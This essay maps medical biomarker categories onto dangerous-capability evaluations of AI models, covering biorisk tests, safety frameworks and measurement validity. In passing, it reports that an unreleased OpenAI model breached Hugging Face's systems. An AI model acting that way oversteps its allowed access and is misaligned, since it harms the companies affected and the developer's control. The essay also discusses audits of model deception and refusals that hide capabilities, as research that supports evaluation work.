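# Diagnostic, prognostic and predictive biomarkers as a way to classify dangerous-capability evaluations of AI models

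## What biomarkers and dangerous-capability evaluations are

Suppose a doctor suspects that a child with a persistent cough and poor weight gain has cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease in which thick mucus clogs the lungs and gut. The doctor wants to know whether the child has the disease, how it is likely to progress if so, and whether a particular drug will help. Doctors answer such questions partly with biomarkers, which are measured characteristics of the body, and they sort biomarkers by purpose. Diagnostic biomarkers are used for the first question, prognostic biomarkers for the second and predictive biomarkers for the third.

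People who test AI models for dangerous capabilities similarly want to know whether a new model can already help someone build a weapon, how soon a later model might, and where a given precaution would do the most good. Medicine has spent decades working out what evidence each type of biomarker needs, but AI testing is much newer and its standards of evidence are still unsettled.

### Biomarkers and the BEST glossary

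The usual biomarker definitions come from the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary written by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. In the spring of 2015, a joint council of the two agencies made common terms a priority because unclear and inconsistent definitions make evidence hard to interpret and can delay new medical products. For example, some researchers used "prognostic" only for people who already had a diagnosis, while others also used it for healthy people who might fall ill later. According to the FDA's *BEST Resource Taxonomy*, the glossary meets a requirement in the 21st Century Cures Act for a classification of biomarkers for use in drug development.

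In the glossary, a biomarker is a defined characteristic measured as an indicator of a normal process in the body, a disease process, or a response to an exposure or treatment. It may be a molecule in the blood, a feature on a scan or a blood pressure reading. The working group excludes measures of how a person "feels, functions, or survives". Those are clinical outcomes, which are what patients and doctors ultimately care about.

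A **diagnostic biomarker** detects or confirms a disease, or identifies people with one subtype of it. The doctor would measure the chloride in the child's sweat, since a high level confirms cystic fibrosis.

A **prognostic biomarker** indicates the likelihood of a later event, such as relapse, progression or death, in people who already have the disease. One example is prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein made by the prostate. When its level rises in a man under follow-up for prostate cancer, the cancer is more likely to progress. The forecast does not depend on a choice between treatments, although the patient may already be on some background treatment.

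A **predictive biomarker** identifies people who are more likely than otherwise similar people to benefit from a treatment or exposure, or to be harmed by it. For example, women with ovarian cancer who carry mutations in the genes BRCA1 or BRCA2 are more likely to respond to PARP inhibitors, drugs that block one of the cell's ways of repairing its DNA. HIV patients who carry the gene variant HLA-B\*5701 are at risk of a severe skin reaction to the drug abacavir.

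"Predictive" is therefore much narrower here than in ordinary speech, because a predictive marker always concerns the difference a treatment makes. A rising PSA level forecasts something, but it is a prognostic marker because it doesn't show which drug would work.

The same measurement can have more than one purpose. BRCA mutations are predictive when an oncologist is considering a PARP inhibitor for ovarian cancer. In a woman with breast cancer they are prognostic, because they bear on her chance of a second breast cancer. Evidence for one use does not carry over to the other. To validate a diagnostic marker, researchers compare its results with the best available diagnosis. For a prognostic marker they follow patients over time and record what happens. A predictive marker usually calls for a randomised trial that includes patients with and without the marker, since those who have it might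 do better whatever drug they took. (The glossary has seven categories in all, and a later review, *The impact of artificial intelligence on biomarker discovery*, keeps the same seven.)

### How evaluators test for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. The main subjects are chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Evaluators use four main forms of test, which differ a good deal in cost and in how closely they resemble the harm.

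The form of dangerous-capability evaluation that costs the least is a set of questions. Some sets are multiple-choice biology exams, and others pose open-ended research questions whose answers are known from experiments. Once such a benchmark exists, evaluators can run it on every new model and compare the scores. In the second form, the model works as an agent, using tools in a simulated working environment to carry out a task with many steps. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio's essay *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* rates an agent task on redesigning a pathogen's genome as far more convincing evidence than a multiple-choice test on college virology. The third form is expert probing, or red teaming, in which specialists question a model over many turns to look for rare knowledge that a fixed list of questions would miss.

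The fourth form is the human trial. Researchers give some participants access to an AI model, withhold it from others, and compare how well the two groups do a task. In biology, the task is ideally done in a real laboratory. SecureBio estimates that developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars and that a well-powered human trial costs millions. It expects that researchers might repeat such trials once a year but not for each new model. The essay uses "evals" only for tests on the model alone and ranks human trials separately, as stronger evidence. Others use the word more broadly. *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, treats benchmarks, red teaming and human trials as part of a single surge in evaluation.

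A human trial measures **uplift**, which is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have. If 10 of 100 novices in a hypothetical trial complete a laboratory procedure using only the internet, and 15 of 100 complete it when they also have the model, the uplift is 5 percentage points. A model may contain a lot of information and still give little uplift if its users could easily have found it elsewhere or if their main difficulty is the manual work.

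A score also depends on how hard the evaluator works at **elicitation**, which means using prompting, tools and further training to get a good performance out of the model. SecureBio regards scores as lower bounds in most cases, because a motivated user with time and money can probably get more out of a model than a standard test run does. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes a further difficulty for outside evaluators. If they can test only the public version of a model, its built-in protections may hide what it can do. A version without refusals brings them closer to seeing the most the model can do, and permission to train the model further brings them closer still. Outside evaluators may also have little time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's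 Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

### Thresholds, safeguards and the decisions that follow

Developers test for dangerous capabilities because they have to decide what to do with a model, and many have published rules for those decisions, called frontier safety frameworks. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and a Californian law both now refer to these frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed those of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They argue that a framework should ideally contain an "if-then" rule: if a measure of risk reaches a set level, then protections of a set strength must be in place.

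The "if" is usually a **capability threshold**, a level of capability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back a model. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes OpenAI's two thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open new ones. The "then" is **safeguards**, measures meant to reduce harm from a model. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter dangerous material out of its training data, screen its conversations for misuse or restrict who may use it.

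Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8, has a table of capability thresholds and the protections for each. One threshold is the ability to give significant help with chemical or biological weapons to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. The protections listed for it include automated filters against misuse, exemptions from those filters for trusted users, and payments to outsiders who find ways around them. The company's first policy was stricter in form. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research institute GovAI, it committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Since a rewrite in February 2026, the policy has separated Anthropic's own plans from its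 recommendations for the whole industry, which the company does not promise to follow alone.

In its current policy, Anthropic also writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. It asks instead for a strong argument that the model is safe. This leaves room for judgement as the technology changes, but it also affects how these tests should be validated, because the policy does not settle in advance what a given score shows. The developer has to argue what it shows, either for one model or for a broad group of them.

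The evaluation results inform decisions about whether to release a model, add safeguards, or delay. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI commits to not deploying a very capable model until it has built safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. Two months later, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI set out plans for stronger safeguards and more testing.

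The case of Astra, an OpenAI model, involved all three. On August 7, 2026, before Astra's release, the company concluded that the model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company began to monitor all use of Astra with tools, including internal use, and kept many Astra workloads on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems. It also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. The evaluations were one cause of that pause. Another was that a different unreleased OpenAI model had recently breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On September 1, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra did meet the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. By then the company was rewriting the framework,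 according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

A developer can also delay a release for reasons broader than any test result. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, saying that safety and security measures had to keep up with the pace of development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

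### The same three purposes for AI?

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) sets out two premises behind much of the reasoning from test results to safety. The first is that a model that does not show a capability under test probably cannot cause harm with it. The second is that evaluators will see precursors of a dangerous capability before the capability arrives. In medical terms, the first premise is a diagnostic claim and the second is a prognostic one, and a test could easily support one without the other. A hard virology exam might separate dangerous models from harmless ones quite well today but give no warning about next year's models, if every model scores near zero until one suddenly scores much higher.

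Neither premise helps much once a model has crossed a threshold, because the developer then needs to know which safeguards will work, on which models and against which users. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, makes the related point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether anyone can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer puts in place and how the developer tests them.

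By analogy with medicine, evaluators would use a **diagnostic evaluation** to decide whether a model has a dangerous capability now. They would use a **prognostic evaluation** to forecast how a capability, or the harm from it, will develop if nobody does anything new, and a **predictive evaluation** to identify the models or users for which a given safeguard will reduce harm most. The model, sometimes together with its users, takes the place of the patient, and the safeguard takes the place of the drug. One set of virology questions might serve all three purposes. A laboratory could read the score as a sign that the model can already guide a novice, extend the trend in scores to next year's models, or use the score to choose the models on which a misuse filter is worthwhile.

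The medical analogy is imperfect. A disease is bad for the person who has it, but a dangerous capability often has legitimate uses. OpenAI, for example, wants models with strong cyber skills to help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. Medical researchers can also enrol thousands of patients in a study, but there are only a few dozen leading AI models to compare, and many of them are closely related.

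Other writers have also applied ideas from medicine to AI. *Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) proposes a clinical science of AI models, sorts its research into fifteen subdisciplines, from anatomy to therapeutics, and treats benchmarks as diagnostic tests. SecureBio compares evaluations to laboratory studies in drug discovery. It hopes to find "correlates of uplift", which are scores on cheap tests that track the results of human trials, much as certain immune measurements track the protection a vaccine gives. SecureBio ranks evidence by strength, from theoretical arguments at the bottom to real incidents at the top, and evidence at any level could be diagnostic, prognostic or predictive.

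As of December 2026, there appears to be no published proposal to classify dangerous-capability evaluations as diagnostic, prognostic or predictive and to hold each type to the matching medical standard of proof. The question is whether evaluators should adopt this scheme, both to organise their tests and to decide what evidence each test needs.

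## Stating what an evaluation is for

An evaluator using the medical scheme must first decide what a test is for, and the score alone does not determine this. Drug developers have the same problem with biomarkers, so the FDA asks them for a **context of use**, a statement of what a test measures, on what, for which decision and under which conditions.

### How the FDA writes a context of use

The FDA's *Context of Use* gives a short template in which the applicant names the biomarker's category in the BEST glossary and then its use in drug development. One example is a prognostic biomarker for selecting patients who are likely to be hospitalized during an asthma trial. If few participants fall ill, researchers cannot tell whether the drug prevented anything. Another example is a safety biomarker for detecting sudden kidney damage from drugs in male rats. Specifying male rats matters because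 evidence from them may not hold for female rats, let alone for people.

A full statement of purpose also includes the conditions under which the use is valid. The FDA's *Context of Use Transcript* gives the example of total kidney volume, measured on a scan. Researchers may use it, together with age and a measure of kidney function, to select patients with inherited polycystic kidney disease for trials of new treatments. According to the transcript, the context of use determines how much evidence the FDA needs, so an applicant who lacks the evidence for a broad use can start with a limited one and expand it as data accumulate.

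The FDA's *Common Context of Use Deficiencies to Avoid* (2026) lists ten frequent faults in applicants' statements, including covering many diseases, combining several uses in one submission, and leaving out the patients. According to the trade publication R&D World, a useful statement also specifies practical details such as the cut-off, the meaning of an "indeterminate" result, and what to do when data are missing or two results disagree.

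AI developers can copy the form of these statements more easily than the FDA's system for qualifying biomarkers. The FDA does not accept biomarkers that only help a company make internal decisions, but most dangerous-capability evaluations inform decisions of that kind. Once the FDA qualifies a biomarker for a particular use, any drug company may rely on it for that use without justifying it again. An AI developer usually has to justify its use of an evaluation itself.

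### Five things to name

For an AI evaluation, the procedure is to name five things and combine them in one statement.

1. The patient is whatever the decision concerns. It may be the model alone, the model with its safeguards, a user with the model, or society.
2. The condition is the state that worries the evaluator, such as the ability to guide a novice through growing a virus.
3. The event is something that may happen later, with a date attached. A diagnostic evaluation has no event.
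4. The treatment is the safeguard under consideration, along with the alternative to it. In a diagnostic or prognostic evaluation, the evaluator just records the safeguards already in place.
5. The decision is what someone will do differently depending on the result.

The entry that the decision depends on determines the evaluation's category. The evaluation is diagnostic if that entry is the condition, prognostic if it is the event, and predictive if it is the choice of where to use the treatment.

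The closest current practice to this is a reporting standard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. It requires developers to describe the capability and the threat behind each test, including the type of attacker. In one of its example answers, the threat is a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, trying to make a dangerous pathogen. Laboratory technique is a major obstacle for such people, so the evaluators ask the model to troubleshoot virology experiments.

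For full marks, the developer must also state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" the capability, and say whether it chose them before running the test. Another example answer uses a cut-off of 60%, the score science undergraduates get. The questions are multiple-choice and probably easier than helping in a real laboratory, so a model that scores below 60% very likely lacks the capability. A higher score means only that the model needs more testing.

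STREAM therefore covers the patient, the condition and the cut-off well. It also asks for predictions about near-term performance, but its checklist has no item for stating each test's purpose. A developer could meet the standard and still leave readers unsure whether a benchmark is meant to diagnose the tested model or forecast its successor.

Most public reporting is much less detailed than STREAM calls for. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) checked the documentation of 635 AI benchmarks against a list of fields that readers need to interpret a result. The median benchmark had entries for only 10.7% of the fields. The list covers much more than purpose, so the figure only roughly indicates how often developers leave the purpose out.

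### Choosing the patient

The patient is the hardest of the five entries to choose, because evaluators run most of their tests on a model but the harm happens in the world. The other entries depend on that choice. The table gives examples from biology.

| Patient | Condition | Later event | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | It can give expert advice on virology experiments | Later versions match a top team of virologists | Filtering dangerous material out of the training data |
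| The model with its safeguards | It gives that advice to people who should not have it | Someone publishes a way around its refusals | A misuse filter on conversations |
| A user with the model | A novice can complete a laboratory procedure | The novice succeeds at harder procedures | Restricted access |
| Society | It is exposed to a risk of human-caused epidemics | An epidemic kills 100,000 people | Any of these, or checks on orders of synthetic DNA |

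McCaslin and colleagues warn against reporting results only for safeguarded models. Refusals can hide what a model knows, so it may look less dangerous than it would be if someone found a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the refusals. The safeguarded model is still the right one to test when the decision is whether the refusals are good enough. A statement of what an evaluation is for should therefore specify exactly which system is tested. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) includes in its description of a tested system the version, the tools, how the evaluator accessed it and any limit on queries.

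When the patient is a user, the model becomes something the user is exposed to, like a solvent in a factory, and the safeguard is like the worker's mask. Carro and colleagues note that studies with human subjects typically treat the AI system's help as an "intervention" whose effect the researchers measure. Calling both the model and the safeguard "the treatment" would be confusing, so it is better to keep that word for the safeguard and call the model the exposure.

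When the patient is society, nobody can run the test, so researchers have asked experts to estimate the risk instead. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports the views of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

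A later survey links effects on users to effects on society. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future laboratory trial in which AI made participants five times as successful. They expected such a result to go with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. The smaller increase makes sense, since laboratory skill is only one obstacle to an attack and few people want to carry one out. All these figures are opinions, and there is no series of epidemics to check them against. But they suggest that a developer needs a separate argument to apply a number from one patient, such as the user, to another, such as society.

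### One measurement, several purposes

The purpose of a measurement depends on how it is used. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group lists BRCA1 and BRCA2 mutations as prognostic and predictive biomarkers, and also as a risk marker in healthy women, because they indicate a predisposition to breast cancer. The laboratory may run the same genetic test for all three uses, which differ in what disease the woman already has, what might happen to her and which treatment her doctor is considering.

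Like BRCA mutations, other biomarkers can have more than one use. Sweat chloride helps diagnose cystic fibrosis, and after the diagnosis it can show whether a drug is acting on the faulty protein. Doctors can also use PSA to track how much prostate cancer a patient has.

*Eval Factsheets* (2025), a proposal for documenting AI evaluations, makes the same point about AI. It distinguishes evaluations for developing a model, choosing between models, deciding on deployment, and research. These categories help readers know who needs the result and how cautious to be, but they don't match the medical ones, since an evaluation for a deployment decision might be diagnostic, prognostic or predictive.

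The characteristic is also separate from the test that measures it. In the National Academies' *Understanding Biomarker Use and Its Potential for Determining Health and Function* (2020), Joseph Menetski of the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health notes that blood pressure is a biomarker however one measures it. In AI, practical knowledge of virology would be the characteristic, and a particular set of questions would be one way to measure it. A context-of-use statement should name both the characteristic and the test.

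### One question set, three statements

Virology experts wrote and reviewed the 279 questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, which cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting. Of these, 172 need images. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a new model, uses only the other 107 and cautions that the results do not represent performance on the whole test. Human experts got 21.1% of the text-only questions right.

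Suppose a developer gives these 107 questions to a new model, which gets 45% right. The developer could interpret the result in three ways. A diagnostic statement might read as follows.

> This diagnostic evaluation helps the developer decide, before release, whether the model alone can give expert-level advice on problems in a virology laboratory. The developer tests a version that has search tools and does not refuse requests on the 107 text-only questions. A score below 21% counts as evidence that the model lacks the capability. If the score is higher, the developer runs a human trial before deciding whether the model has reached the capability threshold for biology.

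The patient is the model alone, and the condition is expert-level advice. The evaluation does not predict a later event. The developer has removed the model's refusals so that they do not hide the condition. A score of 45% means the developer has to run the trial. The statement also shows a gap between the test and the condition, because a model might do well on written questions and still fail to interpret a photograph of a cell culture.

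For prognostic use, the equivalent of the patient is a model family rather than a single finished model, because the family continues to develop as its developer releases new versions.

> This prognostic evaluation estimates the chance that a model family already giving expert-level advice will match a top team of virologists within 12 months, if training continues as planned and the developer does not start filtering virology out of the training data. The developer uses the estimate to decide whether to begin work on stronger security now.

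Here the score of 45% is a starting point, like the first in a series of kidney scans. The developer can use it to make a forecast only if they know what happened to other model families after they reached a similar score. The comparison with human experts, which set the cut-off in the diagnostic statement, does not help predict how fast a model family will improve.

In the predictive use, a safeguard enters as something to choose.

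> This predictive evaluation is meant to identify the models on which a misuse filter for virology will most reduce novices' success at a laboratory task, compared with refusal training alone. The developer scores every model before adding the filter, then adds it only to models above a set score.

The patient is now a novice with a model, and the condition is the ability to complete the task. A developer might want to add filters only to some models because filters cost money to run and sometimes block legitimate scientists. The statement has to name refusal training as the alternative, since a filter may add much less protection to a model that already refuses well than to one with no other protection. The developer would need results from high-scoring and low-scoring models, with and without the filter, to see whether the filter's effect differs between the two groups (a marker-by-treatment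 interaction), so one model's score of 45% is no evidence for this use.

Under the FDA's rule of one context of use per submission, these would be three separate applications. The developer could reuse some of the test runs but would have to support each application with different evidence.

### The four categories left out

The BEST glossary has four more categories, and each has a counterpart in AI.

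A **susceptibility or risk biomarker** indicates how likely someone is to develop a disease they do not yet have. AI developers often want to know how likely a model is to develop a dangerous capability it does not yet have. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a dangerous-capability evaluation assesses whether a system is "approaching (or surpassing)" a threshold. Surpassing the threshold corresponds to having the disease, so a model that is still approaching it is only at risk. Since developers cannot test constantly, they set a safety buffer, measured in months or training computation, and look for test results showing that the model is still that far from the threshold.

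Forecasts about a model's successor are hard to fit into the three-way scheme. Suppose a model cannot guide a novice, but its developer forecasts that the successor will be able to. In the glossary's terms, this is a susceptibility claim rather than a prognosis, because a prognostic biomarker applies to patients who already have the disease. The successor is also a different model, so the forecast is a bit like one about a patient's future child. If the developer treats the whole model family as the patient, the patient stays the same across releases but still lacks the condition at the start.

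The label affects which model families the evaluator should study. To check a susceptibility claim, she would follow families that lacked the capability and record which acquired it and when. To check a prognostic claim, she would follow families that already had it. The label also affects what to do next. Doctors examine susceptible people more often and try to prevent the disease, and a developer can likewise test susceptible model families more often and build safeguards early.

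However, the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group concedes that the line between the two categories can be unclear. For example, arteries begin to clog early in life, and the date of a heart disease diagnosis depends largely on when symptoms appear. Dangerous capabilities also develop gradually, and developers choose the threshold. It therefore seems reasonable to call both kinds of forecast prognostic, as long as the statement records whether the capability was present at the start.

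A **monitoring biomarker** is one that doctors measure repeatedly, such as the amount of hepatitis C virus in a patient's blood during treatment. The AI counterpart is a test that a developer repeats on a schedule or after each round of training. Under *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for reporting the context of evaluations, evaluators would report their monitoring plans, how often they will retest a deployed system, and the criteria for deciding that a result is obsolete. A repeated test can still be diagnostic if the evaluator uses it each time to check whether the model has the capability yet. Monitoring therefore does not need its own category, but a context-of-use statement should include an expiry date.

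A **response biomarker** shows that a treatment or exposure has had an effect on the body. Jeong similarly proposes judging a fix to an AI model by comparing diagnostic tests from before and after it. If a developer trains the hypothetical model to forget some virology and its score falls from 45% to 20%, the fall is a response marker. Response and predictive markers are easy to confuse because both concern a treatment. An evaluator measures a predictive marker before applying the safeguard, to decide where to use it, and a response marker afterwards, to see whether the safeguard had an effect.

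Response to an intervention is easier to measure in AI than in medicine. A patient's disease may change by itself during treatment, so doctors cannot always tell whether a drug caused the change. A fixed copy of a model stays the same between tests, so a developer can compare its scores with and without a filter. It is harder to show that a lower score means less harm. A developer who assumes it does is using the score as a surrogate endpoint, a stand-in for the outcome that matters.

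A **safety biomarker** indicates toxicity from a treatment or exposure. For example, doctors measure liver enzymes in patients whose medicine might damage the liver. The term is easy to misapply to AI, because developers use "safety evaluation" for tests of a model's dangers, which in the medical scheme are mostly tests for the disease. To use the category, an evaluator first has to decide who or what the patient is. If the patient is the model and the treatment is a safeguard, toxicity is the harm the safeguard does. A developer could measure it by counting how many harmless biology questions the model refuses after refusal training. If the patient is a user and the model is the exposure, the model's own dangers count as toxicity, and a dangerous-capability test becomes a kind of safety marker.

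### What "predictive" means in AI writing

AI research often uses "predictive" to refer to forecasting, and usually not in the BEST glossary's sense. For instance, Carro and colleagues say that one aim of an evaluation is to "predict if future models can lead to catastrophic harm", which is a prognostic aim in the glossary's terms.

In machine learning, "predictive" can also mean that a pattern found in one set of cases holds in another. *Machine-Learning Assessment of the Predictive Value of Inflammatory Biomarkers for Cognitive Impairment* (2026) uses the word this way for a blood protein in older Hispanic adults. Of those with a level below a certain cut-off, 42% had cognitive impairment, compared with 87% of those at or above it. The paper calls the protein a predictive feature because it helped to classify people whose data had not been used to set the cut-off. No treatment is involved,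 and in the glossary's terms this is closer to a diagnostic use.

Medical writers are not always strict about these terms either. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group writes that some genetic markers can "predict" whether breast cancer will return, and in the same sentence classes them as prognostic. Doctors also speak of the "positive predictive value" of a diagnostic test, meaning the share of people with a positive result who have the disease.

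A forecast that involves a safeguard may still not be predictive in the medical sense. In its survey of 46 specialists, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked how mitigation measures would change the risk of an epidemic. The answers concern the measures' effect on society as a whole. They would be relevant to a predictive evaluation only if the specialists had also estimated for which models or users the measures would work best.

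A quick way to check whether a claim is predictive is to delete the safeguard from it, because a predictive claim makes no sense without one. "A misuse filter prevents more harm on models with high virology scores" fails without the filter, so it can be predictive. "Models with high virology scores will give novices more help next year" is prognostic because it forecasts an outcome without mentioning a safeguard.

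## Checking that the test measures what it claims to

The three statements about the virology questions need different evidence, but they all depend on the 45% score reflecting how much practical virology the model knows. If a second run gave 25%, or if the model had seen the answers during training, the developer would be wrong to rely on the score for any of the three. Medical laboratories check for such problems before anyone asks whether a biomarker is useful.

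### Analytical and clinical validation

The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group distinguishes two kinds of validation. **Analytical validation** establishes that a test is accurate and precise enough under a specified technical protocol. **Clinical validation** establishes that the result acceptably identifies, measures or predicts the thing of interest, such as a disease. For the child with suspected cystic fibrosis, the first checks whether the laboratory measures the chloride in sweat correctly, and the second checks whether children with high chloride really have the disease. A test needs both because readings that are mostly noise cannot identify a disease, and even a perfectly measured substance may be unrelated to it.

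Poor measurement also causes problems for prognostic and predictive biomarkers. The working group warns that researchers who use a badly measured one to choose patients for a trial may enroll the wrong patients and miss a real benefit.

To validate a test analytically, a laboratory standardizes how staff collect, store and process samples. It measures the same sample several times and checks that other sites and operators get closely matching results. It also measures samples of known concentration and sets the cut-off for a positive result.

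AI evaluators can copy most of these steps and can easily repeat a run on the same copy of a model. But they have no equivalent of the sample of known concentration, because nobody can prepare a model with a known amount of virology skill. A developer could partly make up for this by training two copies of a small model, one with virology papers and one without, and checking that the first scores higher on the test. That would show that the test responds to virology knowledge, but not what score amounts to expertise.

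### Repeated runs and changes of grader

Even a well-run test gives an uncertain score. With 107 questions and a score of 45%, the usual 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way. The result is still clearly above the 21% cut-off in the diagnostic statement, but the developer could not tell whether a later version that scored 50% had improved. Running the same questions again would average out randomness in the model's answers, but not the uncertainty from having only 107 questions. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

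Changing the grader can affect a test's results more than chance does. When answers are open-ended, evaluators often have another AI model grade them, much as a hospital might send samples to an outside laboratory. In *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) audited OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for deception in conversation, then changed parts of the audit while keeping the audited model the same. They generated 120 scenarios, five for each combination of six kinds of deceptive behaviour and four situations, such as a user stating something false. One AI model played the user for up to six turns, and another graded each transcript on ten criteria. A transcript passed only if it met every criterion that applied.

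| What the researchers changed | Share of transcripts that passed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the baseline) | 82% |
| Graded the same transcripts five more times | 81–83% |
| Ran the conversations three more times | 82–87% |
| Had a different model play the user | Above 90% |
| Had a different model grade the transcripts | 80% or 95%, depending on the grader |
| Loosened or tightened the evidence needed to fail a transcript | About 80% or above 90% |

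Rerunning the audit moved the rate by up to five points, while changing the grader moved it by up to 13. Changing the grader also changed which model passed most often. With GPT-5.5 as the grader, GPT-5.5 came first with 82%, against 64% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. With Opus 4.7 as the grader, Opus 4.7 passed 97% of the time and GPT-5.5 80%.

Graders with similar pass rates can still disagree about individual cases. The graders GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 passed 82% and 80% of the baseline transcripts, but of the 36 that at least one of them failed, both failed only ten. They gave the same verdict on 78% of all the transcripts, and two graders assigning failures at random at these rates would have agreed on about 69%. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and here it is about 0.3. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*,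 proposes a minimum of 0.8 for any scoring that decides whether to deploy a model. In Caban's survey of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement.

Adding criteria also makes a grader more likely to fail a good transcript by mistake. Fogliato and colleagues point out that if a grader wrongly fails a good transcript on each criterion with probability α, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful failure across k criteria is 1 − (1 − α)<sup>k</sup>. With an error rate of 2%, about 10% of flawless transcripts would fail with five criteria and 18% with ten. An evaluator could therefore make an unchanged model look worse by splitting each criterion in two.

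The audit tested deception, which is a behaviour rather than a dangerous capability, and multiple-choice biology exams don't need a grader's judgement, so it does not tell us how far scores on biology tests would move with a different grader. But open-ended research questions and expert probing do depend on judgement, so developers who use them should try at least one other grader before comparing a score with a threshold.

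### Prompts, tools and elicitation

Storing a blood sample at the wrong temperature can spoil it, and the way an evaluator presents a question can similarly distort an AI model's test result. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, greatly changed how well models did.

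Laboratories also have to check that they are testing the right patient's blood, and AI evaluators can similarly need to check which model answered a question. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* (2026), Anthropic's protections flagged some questions that outside testers put to its model Claude Fable 5. In the company's own coding tool, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answered instead, and a separate log recorded the switch. Through the programming interface that most testers used, flagged questions produced refusals. Testers had to decide whether to count a refusal as a failure or let the older model try, so one model could get several scores on the same questions.

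When OpenAI tests for dangerous capabilities, it counts refusals as correct answers, according to a passage of its system card for GPT-6 Astra that appears in *GPT 6 Astra: the System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*. (A system card is the report a developer publishes on a model's abilities and safety.) This gives an upper bound on what the model can do. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and refuses 20. Its real ability is probably between 50% and 70%. If the next version also answers 50 correctly but refuses 35, the upper bound rises to 85%, although the model has not shown any new knowledge. The commentary suggests that a few of Astra's large gains may have arisen this way. An upper bound is useful for ruling out a capability but is a poor basis for measuring a trend. Publishing the number of refusals would let readers calculate both bounds.

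Elicitation conflicts with the laboratory's rule of treating every sample identically. A prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another, so an evaluator who uses identical prompts may underestimate some models. If the prompts are tailored to each model, the results may reflect the evaluator's skill at prompting. One compromise is to fix the effort spent on each model, for example the number of staff hours, attempts and tools.

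The purpose of the test affects which error is worse. For a diagnostic evaluation, the developer wants the best performance that anyone could realistically get out of the model. For a prognostic one, keeping the method the same between versions matters more, since otherwise better prompting might look like a better model. This is hard in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the company's graders, datasets and policies change over time, so readers should generally not compare the new safety scores directly with those in earlier cards. OpenAI also corrected Astra's results on a health benchmark 19 days after publishing the card, because it had set up the test incorrectly. A developer who wants to measure a trend should therefore rerun old models with the new method or keep one unchanged test alongside the improved ones.

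### Does the score reflect the capability?

A test can give the same score every time and still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists have long faced this problem with traits they cannot observe directly, such as personality. Kearns explains that a measurement has **construct validity** if it accurately reflects the underlying phenomenon. Chloride is a definite substance, so a chemist can check a reading against it. The ability to give "expert-level advice on virology" is more like a personality trait, so the line between analytical and clinical validation is less clear for AI tests.

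The most obvious threat is that the questions and answers have leaked into the training data. A model that has memorised them may score well without being able to solve a new problem. Evaluators can keep some questions private, or write new ones of similar difficulty and see whether the score falls.

It also helps to know what score a model could get with no skill. Laboratories run blank samples for this reason, and a positive reading from a blank means something is wrong with the test. Caban cites a study in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks in one benchmark.

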